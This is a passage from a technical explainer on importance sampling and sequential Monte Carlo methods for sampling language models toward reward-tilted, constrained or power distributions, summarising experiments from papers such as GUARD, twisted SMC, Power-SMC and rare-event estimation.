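Their test used random strings of 30 bits that had to contain a certain pattern. An initial model trained on only 500 such strings rarely produced the pattern. After training with distributional policy gradient, the pattern appeared about 280 times as often on average, and the model's cross-entropy on new strings was 24% lower. Training on exact samples from the target, which were available in this simple setting, gave a cross-entropy within 2% of that.

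A reward-tilted distribution comes with no held-out samples. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, therefore estimate both divergences from the weighted batch and replace q when the estimate of KL(π ‖ q_θ) is below that of KL(π ‖ q). They keep a running average of Z for these estimates, but Z does not affect the decision. Subtracting one estimate from the other leaves the condition

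Σ w̃(yᵢ) log [q_θ(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] > 0.

So the new model takes over if it gives the weighted samples a higher log-probability, on average, than the old one does.

The rule can't account for responses that q never drew. The published algorithm also compares the models on the same samples it has just used for training, which favours the new model. Each comparison used 20,480 samples, so for the word "amusing", which GPT-2 produced in about six of every 100,000 texts, the first comparison would include roughly one relevant sample.

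Even so, replacing q helped a great deal. Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed sampling models on three words that occurred in about one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 texts. The adaptive version converged faster each time, and its advantage grew as the word became rarer. Total variation distance and KL divergence worked about equally well for judging the models.

### The early experiments on GPT-2

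Khalifa and colleagues trained the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on 17 constraints. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list, and four required text that a classifier gives a certain label. The target was the base model restricted to texts that satisfy the constraint. Tilting the base model by a yes-or-no reward approaches this target as β grows.

They compared the method with three kinds of reinforcement learning:

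- Maximising the reward alone satisfied the constraints quickly, but the texts became repetitive and moved very far from the base model.
- Using the target's unnormalised probability as the reward made the model settle on a few sequences. In one experiment, on very positive texts, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence.
- Adding a KL penalty to the reward helped, but in the same experiment two sentences still made up 80% of the samples.

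Distributional policy gradient stayed closest to the target and had the best diversity scores overall. It satisfied the constraints slightly less often than reinforcement learning with the KL penalty did.

The method can also change how often a model writes about a given subject. Only 7.4% of the biographies generated by a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies were about women, and Khalifa and colleagues aimed for 50%. The closest distribution to the base model that meets this target is a reward tilt, with a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman and β ≈ 2.5. Training raised the share to 36.7%. In another run, they aimed for 40% science, 40% art, 10% sports and 10% business among the biographies. Science rose from 1.5% to 20.1% and art from 10.9% to 31.6%, while sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business stayed near 10%.

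Unequal weights can't explain the shortfall in the first of these runs. With the base model as the proposal, ρ is only about 3.7, so 1,000 base samples are worth about 270 samples from the target. Importance sampling from the base model would have estimated averages under this target well without any training. Unweighted samples from the trained model would give biased averages, so they still need importance weights.

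Another experiment suggests that a model of this size had trouble learning such targets at all. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", which are exact samples from the target. They held out 500 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest. The version that best predicted the held-out texts used the word only 56% of the time, and training the model to use it more often led to overfitting.

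### Minimising the divergence in the other direction

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target π but minimises KL(q_θ ‖ π), as the identity for J(q) showed earlier. Its gradient makes the difference concrete. Up to a constant factor, the update is

θ ← θ + (η/N) Σ log w̃(yᵢ) ∇ log q_θ(yᵢ),

with samples from q_θ, because log w̃(y) = β r(y) − log [q_θ(y)/p(y)] is the penalised reward divided by λ. The only change from distributional policy gradient is the logarithm. A response with a weight of a million counts as about 14, so no single sample can take over a batch in the same way.

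*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) generalises this to a large family of divergences. Each divergence multiplies ∇ log q_θ(y) by its own function of w. The table gives four of these multipliers, shifted so that the first three are zero at w = 1. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two.

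| Divergence | Multiplier | w = 0.000001 | w = 0.01 | w = 100 | w = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ q) | w − 1 | −1.0 | −0.99 | 99 | 999,999 |
| KL(q ‖ π) | log w | −13.8 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log [(1 + w)/2] | −0.69 | −0.68 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| Total variation | 0.5 above w = 1, −0.5 below | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Minimising KL(π ‖ q) gives very large credit to a response that the model generates far too rarely, but hardly distinguishes between responses that are somewhat too common and those that are far too common. Minimising KL(q ‖ π) heavily penalises responses that are far too common, so the model tends to concentrate on responses with high probability under the target. The Jensen–Shannon multiplier limits these penalties and grows only logarithmically for large weights. Like total variation, it requires an estimate of Z, because an unknown factor in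 w no longer drops out. Go and colleagues average the importance-sampling estimates of Z from all stages of training.

The comparison by Khalifa and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the direction of the KL divergence, because the two methods also had different targets. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty targets a tilt of finite strength, while distributional policy gradient targeted a strict constraint. KL(q ‖ π) can't be used for a strict constraint, because a softmax model always gives some probability to texts that violate the constraint, which makes the divergence infinite.

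Go and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed only the divergence. In one experiment, the reward was the log-probability that a text is positive, according to a sentiment classifier, and β was 10. Minimising KL(q ‖ π) gave the highest average sentiment score and the lowest diversity. It reduced that divergence more than the other objectives did, but failed to reduce the other three divergences. Training on any of the other objectives reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. The objectives ranked the same as model size increased from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

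In these experiments, minimising KL(q ‖ π) tended to give high reward and low diversity, while minimising KL(π ‖ q) tended to give low reward and high diversity. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a good compromise in every task that included this comparison. But the loss of diversity was not universal. When the task was to include a rare word, minimising KL(q ‖ π) lowered the model's entropy without a significant difference in the diversity of its sentences. When the target was a distribution that the model could represent exactly, the entropy fell early in training but later recovered.

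Minimising KL(π ‖ q) directly gave the worst results of all the objectives on the rare-word tasks, even when Go and colleagues measured the results by KL(π ‖ q) itself. They suspect that the high variance of the weights is the cause. Larger batches reduced the variance, but the method still performed worse. Since KL(π ‖ q) largely determines how many samples importance sampling needs, it may be better to train proposals on a lower-variance objective and then choose between them by their estimated KL(π ‖ q).

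### Rejection sampling from the trained model

Filtering a trained proposal's draws can also produce individual responses that follow the target more closely than the unfiltered draws do. If no unnormalised weight exceeds a known limit M, accepting each draw with probability w̃(y)/M yields responses that follow π exactly. The average acceptance rate is Z/M, which for the four responses is 0.37% with the base model as the proposal and 92.5% with the uniform proposal. With a neural proposal, however, M is unknown, because a response that has not yet been sampled may be far less probable under q than under the target.

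GUARD, the method in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem for strict constraints. It samples from the trained model until a response satisfies the constraint, then returns that response. Sampling from the base model instead is exact but slow. Using the trained model is faster, and every returned response still satisfies the constraint, but the relative probabilities of these responses are those of q instead of p.

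One equation connects speed and accuracy. Let A be the fraction of draws that pass and q′ the distribution of the accepted ones, so that q′(y) = q(y)/A. Then log [π(y)/q(y)] = log [π(y)/q′(y)] + log (1/A), and averaging over π gives

KL(π ‖ q) = KL(π ‖ q′) + log (1/A).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so reducing KL(π ‖ q) tightens the limit on both the error and the number of rejected draws.

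Further training may not remove the need for the rejection step. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, for some efficient language model and efficient checker, no efficient token-by-token model matches the restricted distribution. In their construction, the base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the checker accepts correct solutions. An exact next-token rule would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution before the model writes one. So although such a rule always exists, a network may be unable to compute it in reasonable time.

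The experiments tested GUARD on two tasks. In the first, Gemma-2B had to write 30-token texts containing "amazing". In the second, a version of GPT-2 had to give sad stories a very positive ending. The experiments also tried prompting the base model to satisfy the constraint and rejecting its failures. Self-BLEU measures how many phrases the samples share, so a lower score means more diverse samples.

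| | "Amazing" | Happy endings |
|---|---|---|
| Draws accepted, base model | 0.23% | 0.5% |
| Draws accepted, trained model | 41.6% | 30.6% |
| Self-BLEU for five-word phrases, exact samples | 0.032 | 0.337 |
| Same, trained model | 0.040 | 0.344 |
| Same, prompted model | 0.156 | 0.554 |

The trained models were about 180 and 60 times as efficient as the base models, with nearly the same diversity as the exact target. Prompting raised the acceptance rate without training, but it distorted the distribution. For instance, "amazing" tended to appear near the beginning of prompted texts but was spread fairly evenly through the exact samples.

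Kim and colleagues still got their best results by drawing the first training samples from the prompted model, since many of these satisfied the constraint. The weights include the prompted model's probability of each text, so they correct for the distortion. Fine-tuning on accepted samples from the base model worked less well for the same number of draws. It had too few examples at first and later stopped improving.

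More draws do not remove GUARD's remaining error. Kim and colleagues also tried methods that converge to the exact target by accounting for p/q. Metropolis–Hastings, a Markov chain method, converged very slowly. Quasi-rejection sampling, which accepts a draw with probability min(1, w̃/c) for a chosen c, had some advantages over Metropolis–Hastings but still took more draws than GUARD. Someone who needs an average under π rather than individual texts can weight the accepted texts by p/q.

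### Distilling a power distribution

Another approach is to run a slow sampler for the target once and train the model on its output. This also minimises KL(π ‖ q), but without importance weights, because the training samples already come approximately from π. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) does this for the power distribution, which is proportional to p(y)^α. This distribution is a reward tilt in which the reward is the base model's log-probability and β = α − 1.

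Lowering the temperature, which raises each next-token probability to the power α, does not produce this distribution. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, but the first has one possible continuation and the second has eight equally likely ones. With α = 4, lowering the temperature leaves the two tokens equally likely. Under the power distribution, the first is 512 times as likely, because the second token's probability is split among eight responses before the power is applied. This gap is the same look-ahead factor as before, and Tomihari and Sato prove a general formula for it, which depends on how concentrated each token's continuations are.

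They used Metropolis–Hastings to draw approximate samples for 500 competition maths problems, with α = 4, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the samples. The table gives its accuracy on 500 other problems.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Distilled | 64.3% | 72.2% | – |

The distilled model answers at normal speed and, at low temperature, does about as well as the slow sampler. But low temperature sharpens the distilled model a second time, so its 72.2% comes from a different distribution than the target. The fairer measure of how well it learned the target is 64.3%, which is below the 71.4% achieved by the method that generated its training samples. Much of the improvement was also available without training. The base model reached 68.3% at low temperature, and 75.6% when Tomihari and Sato took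 four such answers and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

A more probable answer is not necessarily better. Tomihari and Sato show that, as α increases, accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the current power distribution. For a randomly initialised network, power sampling raised the log-probability but left accuracy at zero.

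They also prove that the distilled model's accuracy falls short of the target's by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the average of KL(π ‖ q) over prompts. On long answers this bound can easily be too loose to be useful. If the per-token mismatch is only that between the fair coin and the 55% coin, KL reaches 5 nats over 1,000 tokens and the bound exceeds 100 percentage points. A distilled model with this much mismatch can still answer accurately, but it may be a poor proposal because the importance weights become very unequal.

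Tomihari and Sato survey several methods from 2024 and 2025 that similarly train a model to imitate best-of-N sampling. This reduces the compute needed for each answer, but the target is the best-of-N distribution, which is not a reward tilt.

### Training cost and reuse

Training is worthwhile once it has saved more draws than it used. In the "amazing" task, the base model needs about 435 draws per accepted text and the trained model needs 2.4. Training took 800,000 draws, so it breaks even after about 1,850 accepted texts. For the stories, with a training budget of 1.5 million draws, it breaks even after about 7,600. These estimates leave out the computation of gradients, so the true break-even points are higher. Training therefore makes sense for a service that produces millions of texts, but not for someone who wants a hundred.

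Khalifa and colleagues needed two V100 GPUs for up to 72 hours per training run, even with a model as small as GPT-2. Changing the reward or β changes the target, which generally means more training, although the old proposal may be a good starting point.

Reusing the proposal over many prompts also complicates the update, because each prompt has its own target and its own Z. With a single prompt, using w̃ instead of w only changes the step size, but with many prompts it multiplies each prompt's gradient by that prompt's Z. Under a strict constraint, a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts would then count a hundredth as much as one it solves once in ten. Go and colleagues define the objective as the average divergence over prompts, which removes this scaling but requires an estimate of each Z. That estimate is least reliable on hard prompts, where a better proposal would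 help most.

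## Does reweighting token by token avoid the problem?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can avoid the exponential loss on long sequences, but only if something other than the final reward indicates which partial responses are promising. SMC extends a batch of responses together, and whenever their weights become too unequal, it copies partial responses with large weights and drops those with small ones. Particle filters in weather forecasting work the same way.

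### Extend, weight, resample

An SMC run needs a score ψ(s) for every partial response s. The score defines an intermediate target proportional to p(s) ψ(s). A finished response must have the score exp(β r(y)), so that the last target is π, and the empty response has the score 1. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Extend each of the N partial responses by one token a, drawn from the proposal.
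2. Multiply its weight by p(a | s)/q(a | s) × ψ(sa)/ψ(s).
3. If the ESS has fallen below a threshold, often N/2, draw N partial responses from the batch with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and make all the weights equal again.

The coin example has a fair coin as the proposal and a 55%-heads coin as the target, with ψ = 1 throughout. After 100 flips, a sequence with 60 heads has a weight of 4.5 and one with 40 heads has a weight of 0.08. In ordinary importance sampling, this 55-fold difference stays in the weights until the end. If we resample now, the first sequence gets four or five copies on average, the second probably disappears, and the next 100 flips start from equal weights.

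The estimate of Z is the product of the average weights from each stretch between resamplings. With 1,000 sequences of 8,000 flips, resampled every 100 flips, its relative error is about 38%. Ordinary importance sampling would need more than 10³⁵ sequences for the same precision. Resampling needs far fewer because the variances of the 80 stretches roughly add up, whereas without it the expected squared weights multiply.

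The coin is a favourable case because each flip changes the weight at once. With a reward tilt, the base model as the proposal and ψ = 1 until the end, every weight stays at 1 until the last token. The ESS remains N, so the algorithm never resamples, and resampling anyway would only discard responses at random. The last step multiplies each weight by exp(β r(y)), as in ordinary importance sampling. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) makes the same point for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

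### The ideal score and the proposal it induces

Twisted SMC uses twist functions, scores that predict how a partial response will turn out. Zhao and colleagues prove that the ideal twist is, up to a constant, the look-ahead factor h(s), the average of exp(β r(y)) over the base model's continuations of s. With this twist, each intermediate target is the distribution of partial responses under π.

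Even a perfect twist is not enough if the tokens still come from the base model. In the four-response example, A and D start with the same token, which has h = 2.1, and B and C start with another, which has h = 18.2. Of 100 sampled first tokens, about 90 are the one A and D share, and resampling reduces these to about half the batch. The base model continues from that token to D with probability only 1/901. Because resampling leaves fewer partial responses that can still become D, the chance of getting at least one D falls from 9.5% to 5.5%.

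The twist should therefore also shape the proposal:

q(a | s) = p(a | s) ψ(sa) / Σ p(b | s) ψ(sb),

where the sum runs over all tokens b. Zhao and colleagues prove with a Lagrange multiplier that this choice minimises the variance of the next weight, but there is a shorter argument. For a given s, the average of the next weight under any proposal is Σ p(b | s) ψ(sb)/ψ(s). With the proposal above, the weight equals this average whichever token comes up, so its variance is zero. Any other proposal makes the weight depend on the token.

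This removes only the variance due to the latest token, because the sum can still differ between partial responses. If ψ = h, the recursion for the look-ahead factor makes the weights equal across partial responses too, and the proposal becomes the exact next-token rule for π. A single sequence is then an exact sample, so resampling is unnecessary.

For the last token, the exact rule would require running the reward model once for every possible token, so Zhao and colleagues use a learned approximation and correct for it in the final weight. The estimate of Z remains unbiased no matter how poor the twists are.

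### Learning the twist

Zhao and colleagues train a neural network as the twist by minimising the KL divergence from the true distribution of partial responses to the twisted one, summed over all lengths. They call the method contrastive twist learning, because the update is a difference:

(average of ∇ log ψ(s) under π) − (average of ∇ log ψ(s) under the current twisted distribution).

The first average raises the scores of partial responses that lead to good endings, and the second lowers the scores of those the current twist favours. When exact samples from π are unavailable, the first average comes from complete responses drawn with the current twist and weighted by their true rewards. Each weighted batch improves the next proposal, so this is another form of adaptive importance sampling. Like the earlier methods, it can miss kinds of response that never appear in the batches.

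One can also estimate h(s) by completing s several times and averaging the exponentiated rewards. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found that more completions improved the results but increased the running time proportionally, and trained a network to predict the average instead. Learned twists also add computation at run time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that one design needs two forward passes per token, one for the base model and one for the twist, and that the alternative has limited capacity.

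### Bounds on log Z

The average log of an unbiased estimate of Z also gives a lower bound on log Z, because the average of a log is at most the log of the average. For an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues add one exact sample from π to the batch, keep at least one copy of it through every resampling, and run the other sequences as usual. The average log of the resulting estimate is at least log Z.

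With one draw from the base model in the four-response example, the lower bound is 0.26 and the upper bound is 3.55, while log Z is 1.31. The gaps of 1.05 and 2.24 nats are the KL divergences between p and π in the two directions. Both gaps shrink as the batch grows. With resampling, which picks one response from the batch by weight, the distance between the bounds is still at least the sum of the two KL divergences between π and the distribution of the picked response.

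The upper bound can reveal a failure that can't be seen from the weights alone. For instance, if the exact sample happens to be D, including it raises a typical batch's estimate of Z from 2.8 to 12.8. But exact samples are hard to obtain. Zhao and colleagues used rejection sampling, which sometimes took hundreds of thousands of draws and would be infeasible for many strong tilts.

### Twists against trained proposals

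In the first experiment, a 33-million-parameter model had to write stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Ordinary importance sampling from the base model generally found none. SMC with learned twists and the base model as the proposal gave tight bounds on log Z, given enough samples. The twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer samples. Resampling made no noticeable difference with this proposal, so most of the improvement came from the better proposal.

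Zhao and colleagues then compared single draws from several proposals, without resampling. The table gives KL(π ‖ q) in nats. The infilling task was to write 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token continuation.

| Proposal | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twists, contrastive learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Twists, trained as a classifier (SIXO) | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
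| Distributional policy gradient | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

Contrastive twists and distributional policy gradient performed similarly on the first two tasks, and by the KL rule a handful of samples would be enough with either. Distributional policy gradient was clearly better on infilling, where exact samples were available for training. At the average divergences on that task, it would need about 130 samples, compared with about 7,000 for contrastive twists. PPO, which minimises KL(q ‖ π), had the lowest value of that divergence on toxic stories.

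The models were small and the texts were short. Later work has extended the approach. For example, *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) adds self-distillation. Several recent systems instead avoid learning a twist by choosing targets whose partial responses are easy to score.

### Constraints that can be checked along the way

Some constraints can rule out a partial response. The usual approach is to block every token that would break the rule and sample from the rest, which can lead to dead ends. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give the example of a sentence whose words may have at most five letters. The model can write "30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then no likely continuation is allowed.

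If ψ is 1 for partial responses that still pass the check and 0 for the others, the twist-induced proposal is exactly this blocking rule. The weight is the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is tiny at a dead end, so resampling tends to remove responses that reach one. But computing the weight exactly requires checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000.

Lipkin and colleagues check only the tokens they draw. They sample from the base model, remove each forbidden token they draw, and keep the first allowed one. They then continue in the same way until they draw a second allowed token, which may be the same as the first. If n is the total number of rejections and m is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first allowed one, then (1 − m)/(n + 1) is an unbiased estimate of the allowed probability. For example, with one allowed and one forbidden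 token of probability 0.5 each, the estimate is 1, 0.5 or 0.25, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and its average is 0.5, the true value. SMC's estimate of Z remains unbiased because it requires only unbiased estimates of the weights.

The table gives accuracy and seconds per example, with SMC using five sequences. For molecules, it gives a quality score between 0 and 1 instead of accuracy.

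| Task | Base model | Blocking only | Ten full draws, then filter | Rejection sampling with SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0%, 0.8 s | 56.9%, 1.1 s | 60.0%, 2.8 s | 60.8%, 5.3 s |
| JSON documents | 68.3%, 2.4 s | 78.1%, 3.8 s | 84.5%, 6.2 s | 90.3%, 10.5 s |
| Planning goals | 3.2%, 1.1 s | 18.0%, 0.8 s | 20.5%, 4.6 s | 52.8%, 2.6 s |
| Molecules | 0.150, 0.5 s | 0.568, 0.6 s | 0.539, 2.0 s | 0.568, 1.5 s |
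| Text patterns | 57.0%, 0.1 s | 99.3%, 0.1 s | 78.1%, 0.3 s | 99.0%, 0.4 s |

Reweighting did not improve on blocking for the last two tasks, where the check accepts a partial response only if it can still be completed. The largest gain was on planning goals, where the check also simulated a known correct plan. For database queries, filtering ten full draws was about as accurate and took half as long. The clearest time saving came from not checking the whole vocabulary. On text patterns, checking every token in it took 6.9 seconds per example, about 50 times as long as blocking by rejection.

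### Sharpening the model's own distribution

The power distribution, proportional to p(y)^α, is also easy to score for partial responses, since p(s)^α is known for each one. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses p(s)^α as the intermediate target. By the same argument as for twists, the best one-step proposal is proportional to p(a | s)^α, which is ordinary sampling at temperature 1/α. The next weight is then Σ_b p(b | s)^α, whichever token is sampled.

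The weights still vary between partial responses. With α = 4, each token multiplies the weight by 0.656 if the model is split 90–10 between two options and by 0.125 if it is split evenly. After ten even splits, a response's weight is about 16 million times smaller than after ten 90–10 splits. In general, the log-weight is (1 − α) times the sum of the Rényi entropies of the next-token distributions, which measure how uncertain the model is at each step.

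Some of this variance arises because SMC corrects the weights late. In the earlier example of two equally likely tokens with one and eight continuations, low-temperature sampling misses a factor of 512 between them. SMC makes the full correction one token later, when the weight is 1 after the token with one continuation and 1/512 after the token with eight. An ideal twist would have made the correction at the choice between the two tokens.

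Azizi and colleagues reduce early collapse by raising the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. They used 64 sequences and resampled when the ESS fell below 32. On 500 competition maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracies were:

- 49.6% with ordinary sampling
- 69.0% with low temperature alone
- 72.6% with weights but no resampling
- 76.2% with resampling

Temperature therefore accounts for most of the gain, and resampling for 3.6 points. Metropolis–Hastings sampling of the same target reached 74.8% but took 18 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with about 1.5 times for SMC. SMC's speed depends on running all 64 sequences in parallel on one GPU, so its total computation is far more than 1.5 times that of ordinary sampling. Choosing the most probable of 64 independent responses gave 71.4%.

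SMC does not always beat ordinary sampling. Azizi and colleagues report that it raised Qwen3-4B from 73.6% to 77.8% on these problems. A follow-up, *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), used α = 2 and 32 sequences and reports 82.0% for ordinary sampling and 79.0% for SMC. It found that ordinary sampling from this model was better on four of five benchmarks. The two studies' scores differ more for ordinary sampling than for SMC, which suggests that some of the reported gain depends on how well the base model performs in a given set-up.

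*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related confidence score to resample partly unmasked texts. With four sequences, this method raised average benchmark scores by about three to five points.

### Combining two models

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies SMC to distributions that combine several models or prompts. One such distribution is the normalised geometric mean of two models' probabilities for the whole response. This is also a reward tilt, with the first model as the base model, log [p₂(y)/p₁(y)] as the reward, and β = 0.5.

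Multiplying next-token probabilities and normalising at every step gives a different distribution from multiplying the probabilities of whole responses and normalising once. Chan and colleagues combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" in GPT-2. The step-by-step version gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because generic opening words are likely under both prompts. They then compared both versions with a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. Across 200 completions, the correlation with that prompt's probabilities was 0.96 for the whole-response version and 0.09 for the step-by-step version.

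Their sampler applies the combination rule to the probabilities of partial responses and uses the result as ψ. With ten sequences, combining two prompts beat the better prompt on most tasks, but not on multiple-choice questions. For combinations that favour agreement, such as the product or the minimum, runs with a higher average log estimate of Z tended to be more accurate. Averaging the models' probabilities can't benefit this way, because the accuracy of the exact average is the average of their accuracies. Every sequence requires running each model or prompt, so the computation grows with the number of sequences and the number of models.

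### When the samples share an ancestor

Resampling restores the ESS by copying sequences, and the copies share everything written so far. In the coin example with 1,000 sequences, two sequences chosen at random after a resampling step have the same parent about one time in 370. After 80 steps, the batch descends from only about nine of the original 1,000 beginnings. The estimate of Z is still usable, but any estimate about the first 100 flips depends on about nine samples.

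Azizi and colleagues found that, on average, about 14 of 64 partial responses still had descendants after resampling. This saves memory because the copies can share stored computations until they diverge, but it also discards low-weight beginnings that might have led to correct answers. The problem can be worse when a reward model scores the partial solutions. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that such samplers commit too early and adds an entropy-based step to preserve diversity.

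Ahmadi and colleagues replace equal-weight resampling with chopthin, an existing method that only limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, in their case to 5.8. Chopthin leaves responses with moderate weights alone and splits heavy ones into copies that share the weight. It either drops a light response or keeps it with a larger weight, so that its expected weight is unchanged. The ESS after resampling is at least 13 out of 32.

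On the competition maths problems, the average number of distinct final responses rose from 13.0 to 15.2 out of 32. Across 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks, the share of problems with at least one correct response in the batch rose in 13. But when Ahmadi and colleagues picked one response by weight, accuracy rose in seven cases, fell in six and stayed the same in two. Most of their improvement came from merging identical responses and returning the most common answer, which matched or beat the original method in 14 cases, with gains of up to 10.6 points. An answer chosen this way is no longer a sample from the power distribution.

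### How accurate does the twist have to be?

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for SMC with the base model as the proposal and resampling at every step. The total-variation distance between π and the distribution of the returned response is at most

T × √(A (1 + χ²)/N).

Here A is the largest factor by which one token can raise the look-ahead factor, and χ² is the largest chi-squared divergence of the true distribution of partial responses from the twisted one. If A and χ² stay fixed, N has to grow only like T², not exponentially. But for 1,000 tokens, A = 2, χ² = 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound still requires 400 million sequences.

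Both constants can also be so large that the original problem remains. In the four-response example, moving from the shared token to D raises h from 2.1 to 1,000, so A is at least 474. With a constant twist, χ² can be nearly as large as the ρ − 1 of ordinary importance sampling. The same can happen if a learned twist makes small errors that compound from token to token.

Golowich and colleagues show that even with a perfect twist and A = 2, the number of sequences this form of SMC needs grows at least as fast as √T. Normalising the weights across the batch makes each sequence's survival depend on the others. They avoid this dependence by accepting or rejecting each new token according to the twist, so one sequence is enough when the twist is perfect. They also prove that if the twist can be wrong by a constant factor, no method that ignores later scores can succeed for all lengths with fewer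 than about log T/(4 log log T) sequences. At 1,000 tokens this bound is less than one, so the result matters more for theory than for practice.

A test of the bound used one prompt for the base model and another for the target, so that the exact twist was known. With 32 sequences, the sampling error rose with the KL divergence between the true and twisted distributions of partial responses, in line with the theory.

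On maths problems, however, SMC with a reward model for partial solutions as the twist was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the great majority of 500 problems. On ten of these problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the twist distinguished good partial solutions from bad ones, and found that a larger chi-squared divergence often came with higher accuracy. They suspect that a sharper twist removes more wrong solutions but also loses some kinds of correct ones. That loss would bias estimates of averages under π.

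## How is a proposal found when the event almost never occurs?

When no training batch contains the event, the samples have no information about how to make it more likely, so refitting the proposal requires another signal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model on a related signal that they can compute for every response, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. For very rare tokens, their method needed hundreds or thousands of samples, where plain sampling needs tens of millions. A good signal is easy to write down for a token, but this is much harder for most real failures.

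### The ideal proposal

As β grows, tilting the base model p by a yes-or-no reward approaches conditioning p on the event. If the event has probability μ under p, the limiting target is π(y) = p(y)/μ if the event occurs in y, and zero otherwise. Even an event with μ = 10⁻⁹ has probability over 99.99% under the tilted model at β = 30.

Importance sampling estimates μ by drawing N responses from a proposal q and averaging p(y)/q(y), counting zero for responses without the event. If q = π, the event occurs in every response and every ratio equals μ, so the estimate has zero variance and one draw is enough. But evaluating π(y) requires knowing μ, and sampling from π token by token requires the probability of the event after every partial response.

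For any other proposal, let A be the fraction of draws in which the event occurs, and let q′ be the distribution of those draws. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

(μ²/N) × [(1 − A)/A + χ²(π ‖ q′)/A].

The first part is large when the event is rare under the proposal, and the second is large when the weights within the event are unequal. Suppose the event occurs in 30% of draws and χ² is 9. The bracket is then about 32, so a relative error of 10% requires about 3,200 draws, however small μ is. Plain sampling has A = μ and χ² = 0, so it requires 10¹¹ draws for the same precision when μ = 10⁻⁹.

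### Training on a substitute signal

Iterative Unalignment keeps the event's definition separate from the signal that guides the search, which Yang and colleagues call a surrogate. If the event is that token v appears somewhere in a response of T tokens, the surrogate is the average log-probability of v over all positions,

S(y) = (1/T) Σ log q(v | y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

The model outputs a probability for v at every position, so every response gives a usable gradient even if v never appears. Training goes as follows:

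1. Draw 128 responses from the current proposal, which starts as a copy of the base model.
2. Take a gradient step that increases the average of S(y) − λR(y), where R measures how far the proposal has moved from the base model. The step treats the sampled tokens as fixed.
3. Adjust λ and repeat, for 300 steps in total.
4. Freeze the proposal and draw new responses for the estimate, using exact importance weights.

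The penalty R(y) is the KL divergence of the proposal's next-token distribution from the base model's, summed over the positions in the response. Its average under the proposal is KL(q ‖ p). The calculation at each position uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the sampled one.

Yang and colleagues penalise KL(q′ ‖ π), although the variance formula contains a chi-squared divergence. They explain this choice with a toy example in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the event. Most batches missed the other side and badly underestimated χ²(π ‖ q′), while estimates of KL(q′ ‖ π) stayed close to the true value.

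A two-part event shows why. Suppose both halves are equally likely under the target, but 99.9% of the proposal's hits fall in the first half. The true χ² is 249. However, 88% of batches of 128 hits come entirely from the first half, so their weights are all equal and the estimated χ² is zero. The true KL(q′ ‖ π) is 0.685, and the estimate from those same batches would be 0.692.

The KL estimate is stable partly because missing half of the target adds little to this divergence. The penalty therefore can't force the proposal to cover the missing half, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover kinds of event that the surrogate misses. In practice, the penalty still worked better than a per-token chi-squared penalty, which left the weights within the event spread over many more orders of magnitude.

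Computing the penalty on responses from the base model, which almost never contain the event, did not keep the proposal from concentrating. Applying the penalty only to responses that contained the event also worked poorly, because the early steps then had no penalty.

### Adjusting the penalty

With a fixed λ that is too small, the proposal collapses onto a few ways for the event to happen, and most estimates are far too low. With one that is too large, the event stays rare. The method therefore adjusts λ after every step:

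new λ = λ × exp(0.01 × (target − ESS/n)),

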